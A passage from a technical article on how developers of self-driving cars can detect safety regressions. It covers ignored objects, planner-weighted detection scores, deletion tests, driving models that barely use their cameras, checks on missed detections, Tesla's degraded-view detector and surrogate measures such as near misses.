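A good driver also ignores most objects. For *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), five people reviewed each 20-second recording in a Waymo dataset and marked every road user that influenced the car. On average, they marked 13% of the road users. That figure is probably too high, because it includes road users that only one reviewer marked, which made up 24% of those marked.

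Ignoring an object is efficient if the right plan would be the same without it, and harmful otherwise. The right plan depends on what the car could have known at the time. A pedestrian who stays on the kerb may have no effect on the recorded drive, but a careful driver still leaves room in case she steps off. So an object that turned out not to matter may still have been unsafe to ignore.

A version that attends to fewer objects may therefore be better, worse or both, so counting the objects it uses isn't enough to tell whether it has improved. For example, it would be better if it stopped reacting to parked cars on the far side of a car park.

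### A million pedestrians a week

Suppose a fleet passes a million kerbside pedestrians a week, and one in 100,000, or ten a week, steps into a car's path. Suppose also that the car hits a pedestrian who steps out if, and only if, it has failed to detect them. An update then raises the share of pedestrians the cars fail to detect from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 0.1% | 0.3% |
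| Expected crashes per week | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average time between crashes | 100 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Expected misses in a labelled sample of 20,000 | 20 | 60 |

The new version has a 76% chance of hitting nobody in nine weeks. Detecting the tripling from crashes would take about 11 years on each version, by the earlier formula for comparing two versions. The labelled sample shows the tripling immediately, because a rise from 20 misses to 60 is about 4.6 standard deviations. Even 5,800 labelled pedestrians per version would usually be enough, provided they are different people and not repeated frames of the same one, and the fleet passes that many in an hour. Someone still has to establish who was actually at the kerb without relying on the system under test.

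The calculation assumes that whether the system misses a pedestrian is independent of whether the pedestrian steps out. That may well be wrong, because people who step out from between parked vans are hard to see and give little warning. If the system misses people who step out ten times as often as it misses pedestrians in general, the regression raises the crash rate from one in 10 weeks to one in about three weeks, while the number of misses in the sample still rises from 20 to 60. A crash rate calculated from the sample would still triple, but it would be ten times too low both before and after the regression.

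A worse case is an update that impairs detection only of the people who step out. If the share of them that the system misses rises from 0.1% to 5%, the fleet hits someone every two weeks. But a sample of 20,000 contains, on average, 0.2 such people, so the number of misses stays at about 20. The sample can also overstate the danger. If all the extra misses are people sitting on benches, the sample contains 60 misses but the crash rate doesn't change.

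The miss rate that matters is the one among people who step out in front of the car. Measuring it directly would be far too slow, because collecting 5,800 of these people at ten a week would take the same 11 years. A developer can instead sample people who step off the kerb at a safe distance or emerge from behind something, since they are far more common. This requires assuming that the system misses them about as often as it misses people who step out in front of the car, which is a weaker assumption than independence.

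### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Ordinary detection scores have a similar weakness, because they give a distant parked car the same weight as a car braking hard just ahead. Suppose a test contains 1,000 objects, of which 130 are relevant. The old version misses 10 relevant objects and 90 others, and the new one misses 20 relevant objects and 40 others. The overall detection rate rises from 90% to 94%, while the rate for relevant objects falls from 92% to 85%.

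The simplest remedy is a weighted detection rate:

R = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where dᵢ is 1 if the system detected object i and 0 if it didn't, and wᵢ is larger for objects that are close, fast or in the car's way. Someone has to choose the weights, and a poor choice can hide the very slice that got worse.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner set the weights. They trained a network on recorded human driving to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the map and the true positions of the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two predictions. Their measure, called PKL (planning KL-divergence), is

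PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) ln [Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x)]

where Pₜ(x) is the predicted probability that the car will be in square x at time t given the true objects, and Qₜ(x) is the same probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero.

A hypothetical example with one time step and two outcomes shows how this score separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. With the true objects, the planner gives the car a 90% chance of stopping. If the detector misses a parked car and that chance falls to 89%, the score is 0.0005. If it misses a pedestrian and the chance falls to 10%, the score is 1.76, more than 3,000 times as high.

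When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL rose more if the missing vehicles were faster or closer, while the dataset's standard score hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections on which the two measures disagreed, and 79% of the 730 responses agreed with PKL's ranking of which was more dangerous. That percentage is rough, because some respondents' comments suggest they thought the car had crashed.

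Later work found gaps in PKL. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that the planner isn't given the car's route, so at a junction it can't predict whether the car will turn left or right. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) reports perception errors that were serious for planning but that PKL missed. The choice of average also matters. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes computing PKL for each sample and then taking the mean and the median, but the median would barely change if one scene in a hundred became disastrous.

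PKL also depends on the planner used to compute it. If that planner had learned to ignore people at the kerb, a detector that missed them would score as nearly perfect. Philion and colleagues caution that a robotaxi needs to detect people on the pavement even when they don't affect its path. PKL can reveal objects that a new version misses and, if the developer scores the list that reaches the planner, objects that the version detects but drops before planning. It can't reveal objects that the car's own planner ignores, because it uses a reference planner instead.

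### Deleting and inserting objects

An engineer can find ignored objects by deleting an object from a recorded scene, rerunning the car's planner and measuring how much the plan changes. The engineer can also run the reverse test by inserting an object.

Roelofs and colleagues ran this test on several models that predict a car's path from the positions of other road users. Deleting every road user that the reviewers had not marked as relevant changed the prediction error by 25 to 38% on average, when it should have made no difference. The error rose in some scenes and fell in others. Deleting relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 metres, compared with 0.051 metres for an equal number of irrelevant ones, so the models did distinguish between the two groups. But deleting relevant road users reduced one model's error in 43% of scenes. Comparing the predictions made before and after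 a deletion with each other is a cleaner test than comparing each with the recorded path, because that path is only one of several reasonable ones.

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) notes that the group deletions removed road users together, although the reviewers had judged them one at a time, and a group can matter when no single member does. Deleting objects one at a time can make relevant ones appear irrelevant. If two pedestrians block the same lane, removing either leaves the car stopped for the other. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) therefore puts each object alone on an otherwise empty road and measures how the plan changes. This identifies both pedestrians as relevant, but it would miss a car in the next lane that matters only because a lorry is blocking the self-driving car's own lane.

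When a system works from camera images, the object has to be removed realistically. Blacking out a pedestrian leaves a black shape unlike anything in the network's training data, and the plan may respond to that shape. *What Do They See?* (2026) instead uses an image generator to fill in the background. Even then, traces of the object can remain. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) discarded edits that left such traces, such as the red glare of a removed vehicle's tail lights.

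The developer also needs a threshold, because plans vary for trivial reasons. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, found that reordering PlanT 2.0's list of objects could change its planned speed by about 2 metres per second. They counted an object as relevant only if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than that, or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

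To check for a regression, the developer can delete the same objects from both versions' inputs and compare how often each version's plan changes when the deleted object is one that people have judged relevant. If the new version's plan changes less often, that is evidence of harmful neglect, though a drop for irrelevant objects is an improvement.

Attention maps may not reliably provide this information, although they seem to take less work to produce. Many networks compute attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation, and engineers can display these weights as a heat map over the scene. But later steps may cancel the information that a weight lets through, or not use it.

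Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention with deletion in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, attention identified it 98% of the time. With two relevant objects in a scene, it found only about 48% of them. When it flagged a single object on a straight road, deletion confirmed that the object was relevant only 25 to 28% of the time. These are the best results for each measure, at different settings, and the coarse thresholds also count objects with a small real influence as irrelevant. Attention tended to focus on whatever was directly ahead. In one junction scene, it highlighted a car that was leaving but missed another that was crossing the self-driving car's path. Comparing attention maps before and after an update is therefore a weak test for regressions, whether the map has narrowed or stayed the same.

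### High scores without the cameras

The best-known case of planners ignoring the scene comes from *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023). At the time, researchers ranked end-to-end systems on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, by how closely a planned path matched the human driver's over the next three seconds. Li, Yu and colleagues built a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle (its heading) and a command such as "turn left", and compared it with VAD, a leading camera-based system that also received the car's own motion.

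| System and input | Average path error | Planned paths that hit the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, no cameras | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD, all cameras blank | 0.46 m | 3.7% |
| VAD, reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 2.8% |

With blank cameras, VAD's object detection score fell to zero, yet its path error rose by only 9 centimetres. Giving it the wrong speed harmed its performance far more. Blank cameras could have so little effect because 73.9% of the benchmark is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. The recording also keeps the car on the human driver's path whatever the system plans, so its errors have no consequences. Li, Yu and colleagues' kerb measure did show some of the harm.

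A developer who compared two versions by path error alone could therefore approve one that had stopped using its cameras. Even after this finding, a survey from the end of 2025, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, still compares systems by their path error on nuScenes.

### Whether newer models use the scene

Many research systems are now based on vision-language models, and some write out their reasoning before producing a path. Results since 2025 are mixed, and worse than the written reasoning suggests.

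Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained such models on recorded drives with different inputs removed. They tested each model in a simulator that moved the car according to the model's plans while other traffic replayed the recording. A model with camera images, written reasoning and a text description of the car's motion and route scored 92.4 out of 100, while a model with only the description scored 92.5. The full model still scored 92.3 when given images from a contradictory scene, but a model trained without the description scored only 79.2. So the old shortcut persisted in a new kind of network and in a test where the car moves. However, the researchers trained these models themselves, and the description gave them a very easy shortcut.

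Manalu and colleagues tested four published driving models and found that blanking the cameras moved the planned path by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. This shows that the models use their cameras, but not that they respond to every important object, since a path can depend on the lane markings and not on the pedestrian. The models' written explanations don't settle this either. When the researchers erased an object cited in an explanation, the new explanation no longer mentioned it, but the new path didn't always match the new explanation. For one of the four models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, the path went to the side stated in the explanation in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance.

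Cercola and colleagues tested how the same model responds to a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for the obstacle. A simple classifier reading the network's internal representation could tell the two apart almost perfectly, so the network had detected the obstacle. Yet 58% of its planned paths ran into it. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane in another test, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned stopping point moved by 0.41 metres.

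Replanning while driving didn't prevent collisions. In 24 reconstructions of real streets, putting a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead raised front-end collisions from about one run in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid it. The network was still capable of braking. When the researchers fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path, without retraining anything, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures were with the obstacle at 8 metres, where there was too little room to stop.

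This is the clearest published example of a model ignoring an object, and ordinary testing would probably not have found it. In 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the model's paths touched the object. Most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, which required no braking. Human drivers seldom approach a blocked lane at speed, so recordings contain very few cases that would reveal whether a model ignores the obstacle.

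All the hazards were simulated or edited into reconstructions, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often a real car would crash. The full diagnosis covers only Alpamayo-1.5. In smaller tests of two other models, Senna chose to slow or stop 12% of the time whether or not there was a hazard, and VaVAM collided in the same scenes as Alpamayo-1.5, at the same rate. Running two successive versions of a model on the same paired scenes would show whether an update had made the plan less responsive to obstacles, even if detection had stayed the same or improved.

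### Discarding parts of the image

A developer can also deliberately make a system neglect part of its input to save computing time. A vision-language model cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Several cameras and several past frames produce so many tokens that researchers have devised ways to discard most of them. If the discarded tokens are the ones that depict a cyclist, the system neglects the cyclist.

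*Prune2Drive* (2025) proposes one such method and reports cases where it fails. The method keeps patches that differ from one another, so a large object of uniform colour loses most of its tokens. In the paper's examples, very few tokens were left for an orange bus and three white vehicles. School buses are also large and mostly one colour, so they are an obvious slice to test.

Counting the surviving tokens isn't enough. *ST-Prune* (2026) shows a dangerous scene in which a model answered that there were no risks to the car when it used either of two earlier methods. One of those methods had kept about as many tokens near the critical vehicle as the paper's own method did. The researchers think leftover background tokens diluted the useful ones. This is a single scene, chosen to favour their method, but it shows that information can reach a model without affecting its answer.

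Developers can shrink the network instead. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives simulated examples in which shrunken models collided with queues, slow traffic and a bus stopped partly in their lane. Behind one slow vehicle, two of the shrunken models crashed after outputting the same intention to keep their distance as the models that didn't crash. The examples don't give a failure rate, but they suggest comparing the full and reduced models' plans when a new version has to run faster on the same computer. Both models would be tested on the same buses, queues and pedestrians, with each object present and then deleted.

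## Estimating what the car failed to see

To count the pedestrians a car missed, someone has to know how many were there. The car's log can't supply that number because it lists only what the software detected. If it lists 997 people at the kerb, there may have been 997 or 1,050. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) confirmed that missed detections are dangerous. In more than 18,000 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, hiding vehicles from the software that controls the car significantly raised the odds of a collision.

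A developer can work out the miss rate afterwards from a recording. Other methods take less work because they don't need a list of the real objects. They look for contradictions in the software's output or predict from the camera images how well the detector is doing. But these methods produce alarms, and turning alarms into a miss rate is harder than it looks.

### Hindsight labelling

Hindsight labelling uses later views of an object to correct earlier ones. For example, a pedestrian who appears as a few dark pixels at 60 metres is unmistakable at 10 metres. The car saves its raw sensor data, and a larger model on the developer's computers processes the whole recording, including frames recorded after the car acted. This model can spend minutes on a scene that the car had to interpret in a fraction of a second. It links its detections of each object into a track, then follows the track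 back in time to calculate where the object was in every earlier frame. An analyst compares these positions with what the car detected at each moment.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at 50 km/h and first detects her at 40 metres, although she was in plain view from 60. At ten frames a second, the car missed her in about 14 frames, which count as one late detection. The delay did no harm, because a car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in about 21 metres. But if an update reduces the typical distance of first detection from 60 metres to 40, hindsight labels will reveal the loss while the car still has 19 metres to spare. Crashes with people standing in the road would start to increase only after the typical distance had fallen further, to roughly 20 metres.

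The labeller also has to establish that the pedestrian was visible at 60 metres. If a parked van hid her until the car was 40 metres away, the car missed nothing. Lidar helps because a pulse that reached the place where she stood shows that nothing was blocking the view.

Hindsight doesn't help with objects that never come into clear view. A cyclist may cross 80 metres ahead and disappear down a side street, or the car may turn off before it reaches someone standing in the dark. The method works best for objects the car drives close to, which are often the ones that matter most to its plan.

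To estimate a miss rate, the developer also needs randomly chosen recordings, because the usual triggers for saving a clip don't fire on many misses.

### Auditing the labeller

The labeller is another neural network, and it sometimes labels an object that isn't there, such as a person where there is only a poster. When real misses are rare, a few false labels can outnumber them. In the earlier example, a fleet passes a million kerbside pedestrians a week. Suppose the labeller finds 800 that the cars missed, but also labels one false pedestrian for every 1,000 real ones. The cars rightly detected nobody in those 1,000 places, so each one counts as a miss and the reported total rises to 1,800. Correcting the total takes little work. If people check a random 400 of the reported misses and find that 178 are real, the developer can scale the total down to about 800.

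Omissions are harder to correct because nothing in the labels points to them. People have to label a random sample of recordings from scratch, without seeing the output of the car or the labeller, since existing labels could draw their attention away from the gaps. The developer can then combine the two sources:

miss rate = (misses the labeller found ÷ all pedestrians) + (misses only people found ÷ pedestrians in the audit)

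The table applies this to an update that triples the miss rate.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the labeller found, among 1,000,000 pedestrians | 800 (0.08%) | 800 (0.08%) |
| Further misses only people found, among 20,000 pedestrians | 4 (0.02%) | 44 (0.22%) |
| Estimated miss rate | 0.10% | 0.30% |

The new version's extra misses are all pedestrians the labeller also misses, so the labeller's figures show no change and only the audit reveals the regression. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of about 0.09 to 0.13% and 0.24 to 0.38%, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Even if people had found no further misses among the 20,000, the earlier rule for zero events implies that the rate of such misses could still have been as high as 0.015%.

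In this example, the audit alone would have been enough. The labeller is more useful for rare slices. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the audit contains about 20 wheelchair users and the full set contains 1,000.

The developer must also use the same labeller for both versions. An improved labeller finds more of the car's misses, so using it only on the newer version will make that version look worse than the older one.

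### Contradictions between frames and sensors

If a car is detected in the first and third of three consecutive video frames but not the second, it was almost certainly present in all three. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) uses such gaps to find missed cars without labels. Its system tracks each detected car from frame to frame and records a possible miss wherever the tracker predicts a car but the detector reports none. A second check uses a stereo camera, which takes two images from slightly different positions. The system shifts each detection in the right image to its expected place in the left image and records a possible miss if there is no matching detection there. Trackers and shifted positions are often wrong, so a classifier then predicts which possible misses are real.

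The researchers trained the system on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings. With the most accurate of three detectors, the classifier's average precision on the frame-to-frame candidates was 0.94. A score of 1 would mean that every real miss ranked above every false alarm. Accepting all the candidates scored 0.87. These scores cover only the misses that produced a candidate, so they don't measure the share of all missed cars that the system found.

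The overlap between the two checks gives a rough estimate of the share of misses they found. The frame check flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo check 1,509, with 493 in common, so the frame check caught about a third of what the stereo check caught. If it also caught a third of all misses, there were about 4,100 in total, of which the two checks together found 2,351. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate assumes that the two checks are independent and that the flagged misses are real. It also leaves out any car that neither check could have flagged.

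Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find a car that the detector never detects at all. This is a serious weakness when looking for regressions, because the number of alarms can fall as the detector gets worse. Suppose a detector finds a distant cyclist in any given frame with probability q, independently of the other frames. The chance that it finds, misses and finds the cyclist in three successive frames is

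q × (1 − q) × q = q²(1 − q)

The flicker rate is 8.1% when the detection rate q is 0.9 and 6.3% when q is 0.3. An update that cut the detection rate from 90% to 30% would therefore reduce flickering by about a fifth, and a developer who watched only the flicker count would mistake this for an improvement.

Comparing different sensors can avoid this problem, because lidar may detect a cyclist whom the camera software never finds. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote this and other checks as short functions called model assertions. One counts the vehicles that a lidar network detects but that have no match in the camera network's output. Another flags objects that flicker in and out of the detections. The researchers examined 50 random alarms from each check and found a real error behind 98% of the lidar–camera alarms and 96%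 of the flicker alarms. However, the flicker test used street video of traffic at night, not recordings from a car.

Those percentages are the share of alarms that pointed to real errors. Kang and colleagues don't report what share of all misses their checks caught. The camera detector in the lidar test also scored only 10.6 out of 100, so there were many real errors to find. If a much better camera system missed one vehicle in 1,000 and the lidar network reported nonexistent vehicles equally often, about half of the alarms would be false.

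Still, these checks can find errors that other triggers miss. Some of the errors they flagged were at the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence, so a search for uncertain predictions would not have found them. Another check could flag objects that keep changing class, as the woman in Tempe did in Uber's software. Such a check on Uber's earlier logs might have exposed the fault before the crash. Kang and colleagues also found errors in human-made labels, which is a good reason to have two people label each recording in an audit.

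A developer without a second kind of sensor can run several networks on the same images and look for disagreements, as Lai and colleagues' more recent system does. This won't reveal mistakes that all the networks share.

### Predicting how well the detector is doing

Another approach is to train a second network to recognise images on which the detector does badly. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2021) describes an alarm that uses the detector's internal features for each image to predict whether the detector's mean average precision (mAP) will fall below a threshold. This score is lower when the detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or places them badly.

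The researchers used KITTI and BDD, a larger collection of driving videos. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, the alarm caught 52 to 66% of the bad frames. When they trained on one and tested on the other, it caught 79 to 82%. The higher figures may not mean the alarm worked better, because the researchers give no false-alarm rate, and their other results imply that it was high in at least one case.

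In that case, the alarm caught 81.4% of the bad frames. But given one bad frame and one good frame, it rated the bad one as more likely to be bad only 58.7% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Whenever the bad frame in a pair sets off the alarm and the good one doesn't, the alarm has ranked them correctly. So if f is the share of good frames that set off the alarm,

0.814 × (1 − f) ≤ 0.587, which means f ≥ 0.28

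At least 28% of the good frames must have set off the alarm. An alarm that went off at random on 81% of all frames would have caught about as many of the bad ones.

The method also assumes that the detector's parameters stay fixed. An update changes the internal features that the alarm uses, so the developer has to retrain the alarm on labelled images for each version. The same labels could be used to measure the new detector directly. Fewer alarms after an update may mean that the detector has improved or that the new alarm is less sensitive. The alarm is more useful between updates, when it can help find conditions in which a fixed version does badly.

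### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean worse

An alarm can also rely only on images of the scene, without using any information from the driving software. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a tool built around an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns only from normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle measures the difference between the original and rebuilt images and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a level that normal driving should rarely reach.

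The researchers tested SelfOracle on simulated cars in rain, snow and darkness, conditions absent from the driving networks' training data. Over 72 simulations, it predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance. Its false-alarm rate in normal conditions was 1%. A car that ran one check a second would therefore raise 36 false alarms an hour, which is far too many to stop for but perhaps acceptable for choosing recordings to review.

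However, SelfOracle's result depends only on the images, so it would raise the same alarms on a given recording whether the driving network was good or ignored every pedestrian. A hypothetical fleet shows how far alarms and performance can diverge.

| | Frames flagged as unfamiliar | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, ordinary week | 2% | 0.1% |
| Old version, first snow of the winter | 20% | 0.1% |
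| New version, ordinary week | 2% | 0.3% |

In this example, the old version handles snow well, so the tenfold rise in alarms is harmless. The new version misses three times as many pedestrians in familiar scenes, but the alarm rate doesn't change. Waymo's school-bus regression resembled the second case. A bus with its stop arm out produced the same kind of camera images before and after the August 2025 release, so an alarm for unfamiliar images could not have shown that the new software was worse. A jump in alarms from one week to the next is still a good reason to audit that week's recordings.

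### Errors that the car and its checker share

All these methods can fail if the checker misses the same objects as the car. If each misses 1% of pedestrians and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one pedestrian in 10,000. But if the checker misses 30% of the pedestrians the car misses, both will miss 30 in 10,000. Errors often coincide because the same things make a person hard for both to detect, such as dark clothing or a posture that is rare in the data both networks learned from.

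Training can increase the overlap if the developer uses hindsight labels to train the car as well as to test it, because the car learns to reproduce the labeller's omissions. The next version's measured detection rate will then rise because it agrees with the labeller more often, partly by detecting more people and partly by leaving out the same people the labeller does.

A developer can reduce the overlap by giving the checker different sensors and training data, and can measure what remains with human audits, as long as the audited recordings stay out of training. But human reviewers miss things too. If low sun has turned part of an image white, a reviewer won't see a lorry there either, so the evidence has to come from another sensor or from frames recorded before or after the glare.

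### Tesla's degraded-view detector

Glare is also central to a federal investigation of Tesla, whose supervised driving system relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of this software on 18 March 2026, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The regulator had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was about to analyse six more recent incidents.

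In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the detector did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA said that in each of them the driving system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The driving software and its monitor had therefore failed together, which can easily happen when both depend on the same cameras.

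Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that even the updated detector fails to recognise poor visibility or to give an adequate warning.

Nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because there is no crash to investigate when a warning works and the driver takes over. In its notice closing the earlier stage of the investigation, NHTSA also reports that crashes may have been under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

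The regulator has since asked for the figures that would measure the detector's performance. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests counts of true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two generations of the detector, along with their alarm thresholds. It also asks about every change Tesla made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, whether any of them caused more misses, and about a 2024 update that changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reply was due by 12 August.

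NHTSA notes in its letter that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents. It asks Tesla to define the term, explain whether the definition has changed and provide any comparisons between versions. These comparisons might show that an update made the detector worse, which the crashes alone don't show. Their usefulness will depend on how Tesla decided which test images were degraded. If Tesla used an earlier version of the detector to decide, the test would leave out the glare and dust that both versions fail to recognise.

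## Near misses, rule violations and interventions as early signs

Finding the pedestrians a car missed takes labelled recordings and human audits. It is much easier to count the times a car braked hard, came too close to someone, broke a traffic rule or needed a person to step in. Developers count these surrogate events because they expect their frequency to rise and fall with crash risk. The events happen often enough to reveal a change within hours, but a version of the system that detects less can also produce fewer of them.

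### Measuring a near miss

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. For a car approaching something in its path,

TTC = distance to the object / closing speed

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where two paths cross:

PET = time the second road user reaches the shared area − time the first one leaves it

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its path 19 metres ahead. She needs 2.0 seconds to get across. The time to collision (TTC) is 19 / 10 = 1.9 seconds, so without braking the car would hit her just before she got clear. The car starts to brake at 3 m/s² half a second later, when it is 14 metres away and the TTC is 1.4 seconds. It reaches her crossing point 2.5 seconds after she stepped out, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 seconds.

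Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for TTC, which makes this encounter a near miss. They also measure whether a car has room to stop by dividing the distance to the conflict point by the shortest stopping distance. The encounter was safe by that measure, because a car that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 7.1 metres to stop from this speed, and it had twice that when it began to brake. The braking was also too gentle to count as hard under California's definition, which requires more than 5 m/s². A developer should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that favours the new version.

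Time-to-collision (TTC) misses some dangerous situations. A car following two metres behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite TTC, because the gap isn't closing. Counting violations of a minimum safe distance would catch this. TTC also has difficulty with sideways movement. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) simulated articulated lorries cutting in front of cars. An existing version of TTC that allows for sideways movement identified 7 of 15 sideswipes, and their improved version identified 14.

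### Fewer miles, if the ratio stays fixed

Detecting a doubling of Waymo's injury crash rate takes about 27 million miles on each software version. Detecting a doubling in the rate of an event 1,000 times as common would take about 27,000 miles, which the fleet covers in just over an hour.

This works only if the ratio of crashes to events is the same for both versions:

crashes per mile = events per mile × crashes per event

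If an update cuts hard-braking events by 20% but raises crashes per event by 50%, crashes rise by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), even though the surrogate measure, hard braking, improves.

Checking the ratio takes as many crashes as the comparison it was supposed to replace. The developer has to wait for the same 27 million miles to find out whether crashes per event have doubled. To get an answer sooner, the developer has to rely on evidence from elsewhere that crashes and events rise and fall together.

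The largest recent test of this kind covers human drivers. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on roads in California and Virginia. After adjusting for road type, ramps and number of lanes, they found more crashes on road segments with more hard braking in both states, but the relationship was much stronger in Virginia. If their model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California, compared with the 100% increase that a fixed ratio of crashes to hard braking would produce.

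Noise may explain part of that shortfall, because the braking data came from recent driving and random error in sparse counts makes any relationship look flatter than it is. Even so, a conversion factor that differs more than tenfold between two states is too inconsistent to apply to a robotaxi.

Li, Shahane and colleagues cite two conditions for a good surrogate: it should have similar causes to the crashes it stands for and correlate strongly with them. Hard braking comes closest to meeting both for rear-end crashes. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a 2021 study of eight junctions with traffic lights, in which rear-end crashes were strongly associated with hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line.

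These studies compare places, but a developer needs to compare software versions. A badly designed junction causes both hard braking and crashes, so the two counts rise together. But if an update makes the car brake more gently for comfort, hard braking falls even though the hazards are the same.

### The pedestrian the car never brakes for

Surrogate events fail worst when the car doesn't detect the hazard. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 pedestrians a week who step out so close that the car has to brake hard. The car stops in time if its software detects the pedestrian. Otherwise it drives on, and the pedestrian jumps clear 99 times in 100. An update then raises the number of these pedestrians the software misses from 1 a week to 10.

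| Expected over nine weeks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-braking events | 8,991 | 8,910 |
| Near misses with undetected pedestrians | 8.9 | 89 |
| Crashes | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The new version is ten times as dangerous to these pedestrians, but it brakes hard slightly less often and has a 41% chance of no crashes in nine weeks. The 80 extra near misses would reveal the regression at once if anyone recorded them. The car can't record them because calculating a TTC or a PET requires the pedestrian's position, which the software doesn't have, so its log shows an empty road.

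The developer can fix this by getting the positions from another source. Hindsight labels can supply them if the car's sensors recorded the pedestrian and the labeller finds her. The developer can then calculate the TTC and PET that the car should have logged. It can also replace the count of hard-braking events with the percentage of times the car braked when someone was really in its way. In the example, that rate falls from 99.9% to 99%, which is a clear warning, while the raw count had looked like a small improvement.

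Sensors beside the road are more independent because they share no hardware or software with the car. Salah and colleagues favour roadside lidar, which can track everyone within about 100 metres but loses range in heavy rain, fog and snow. They warn that a system can score well on ordinary detection tests and still be unfit for measuring near misses, because tracking tends to break, or to swap two people's identities, where road users are negotiating who goes first. A roadside unit also covers only one site, and someone has to match each passing car to its software version. The cameras on Austin's school buses unintentionally provided this kind of independent check.

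### Rule violations and requests for help

Outsiders can observe traffic-rule violations, and counting them requires neither a near miss nor a threshold in seconds. Waymo's school-bus regression came to light through violations, without any collisions. But software that fails to recognise a sign can't log that the car disobeyed it, and outside counts depend on how many cameras and police officers are present. A total that combines slight speeding with passing a stopped school bus would also be a poor measure of danger.

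Requests for remote assistance measure how often the software detects that it needs help. Requests fall if an update makes the software better at handling roadworks, but they also fall if the update makes it overconfident, or if an engineer raises the level of uncertainty at which the car requests help. To distinguish these cases, a reviewer needs to examine a sample of drives through roadworks where the car didn't request help.

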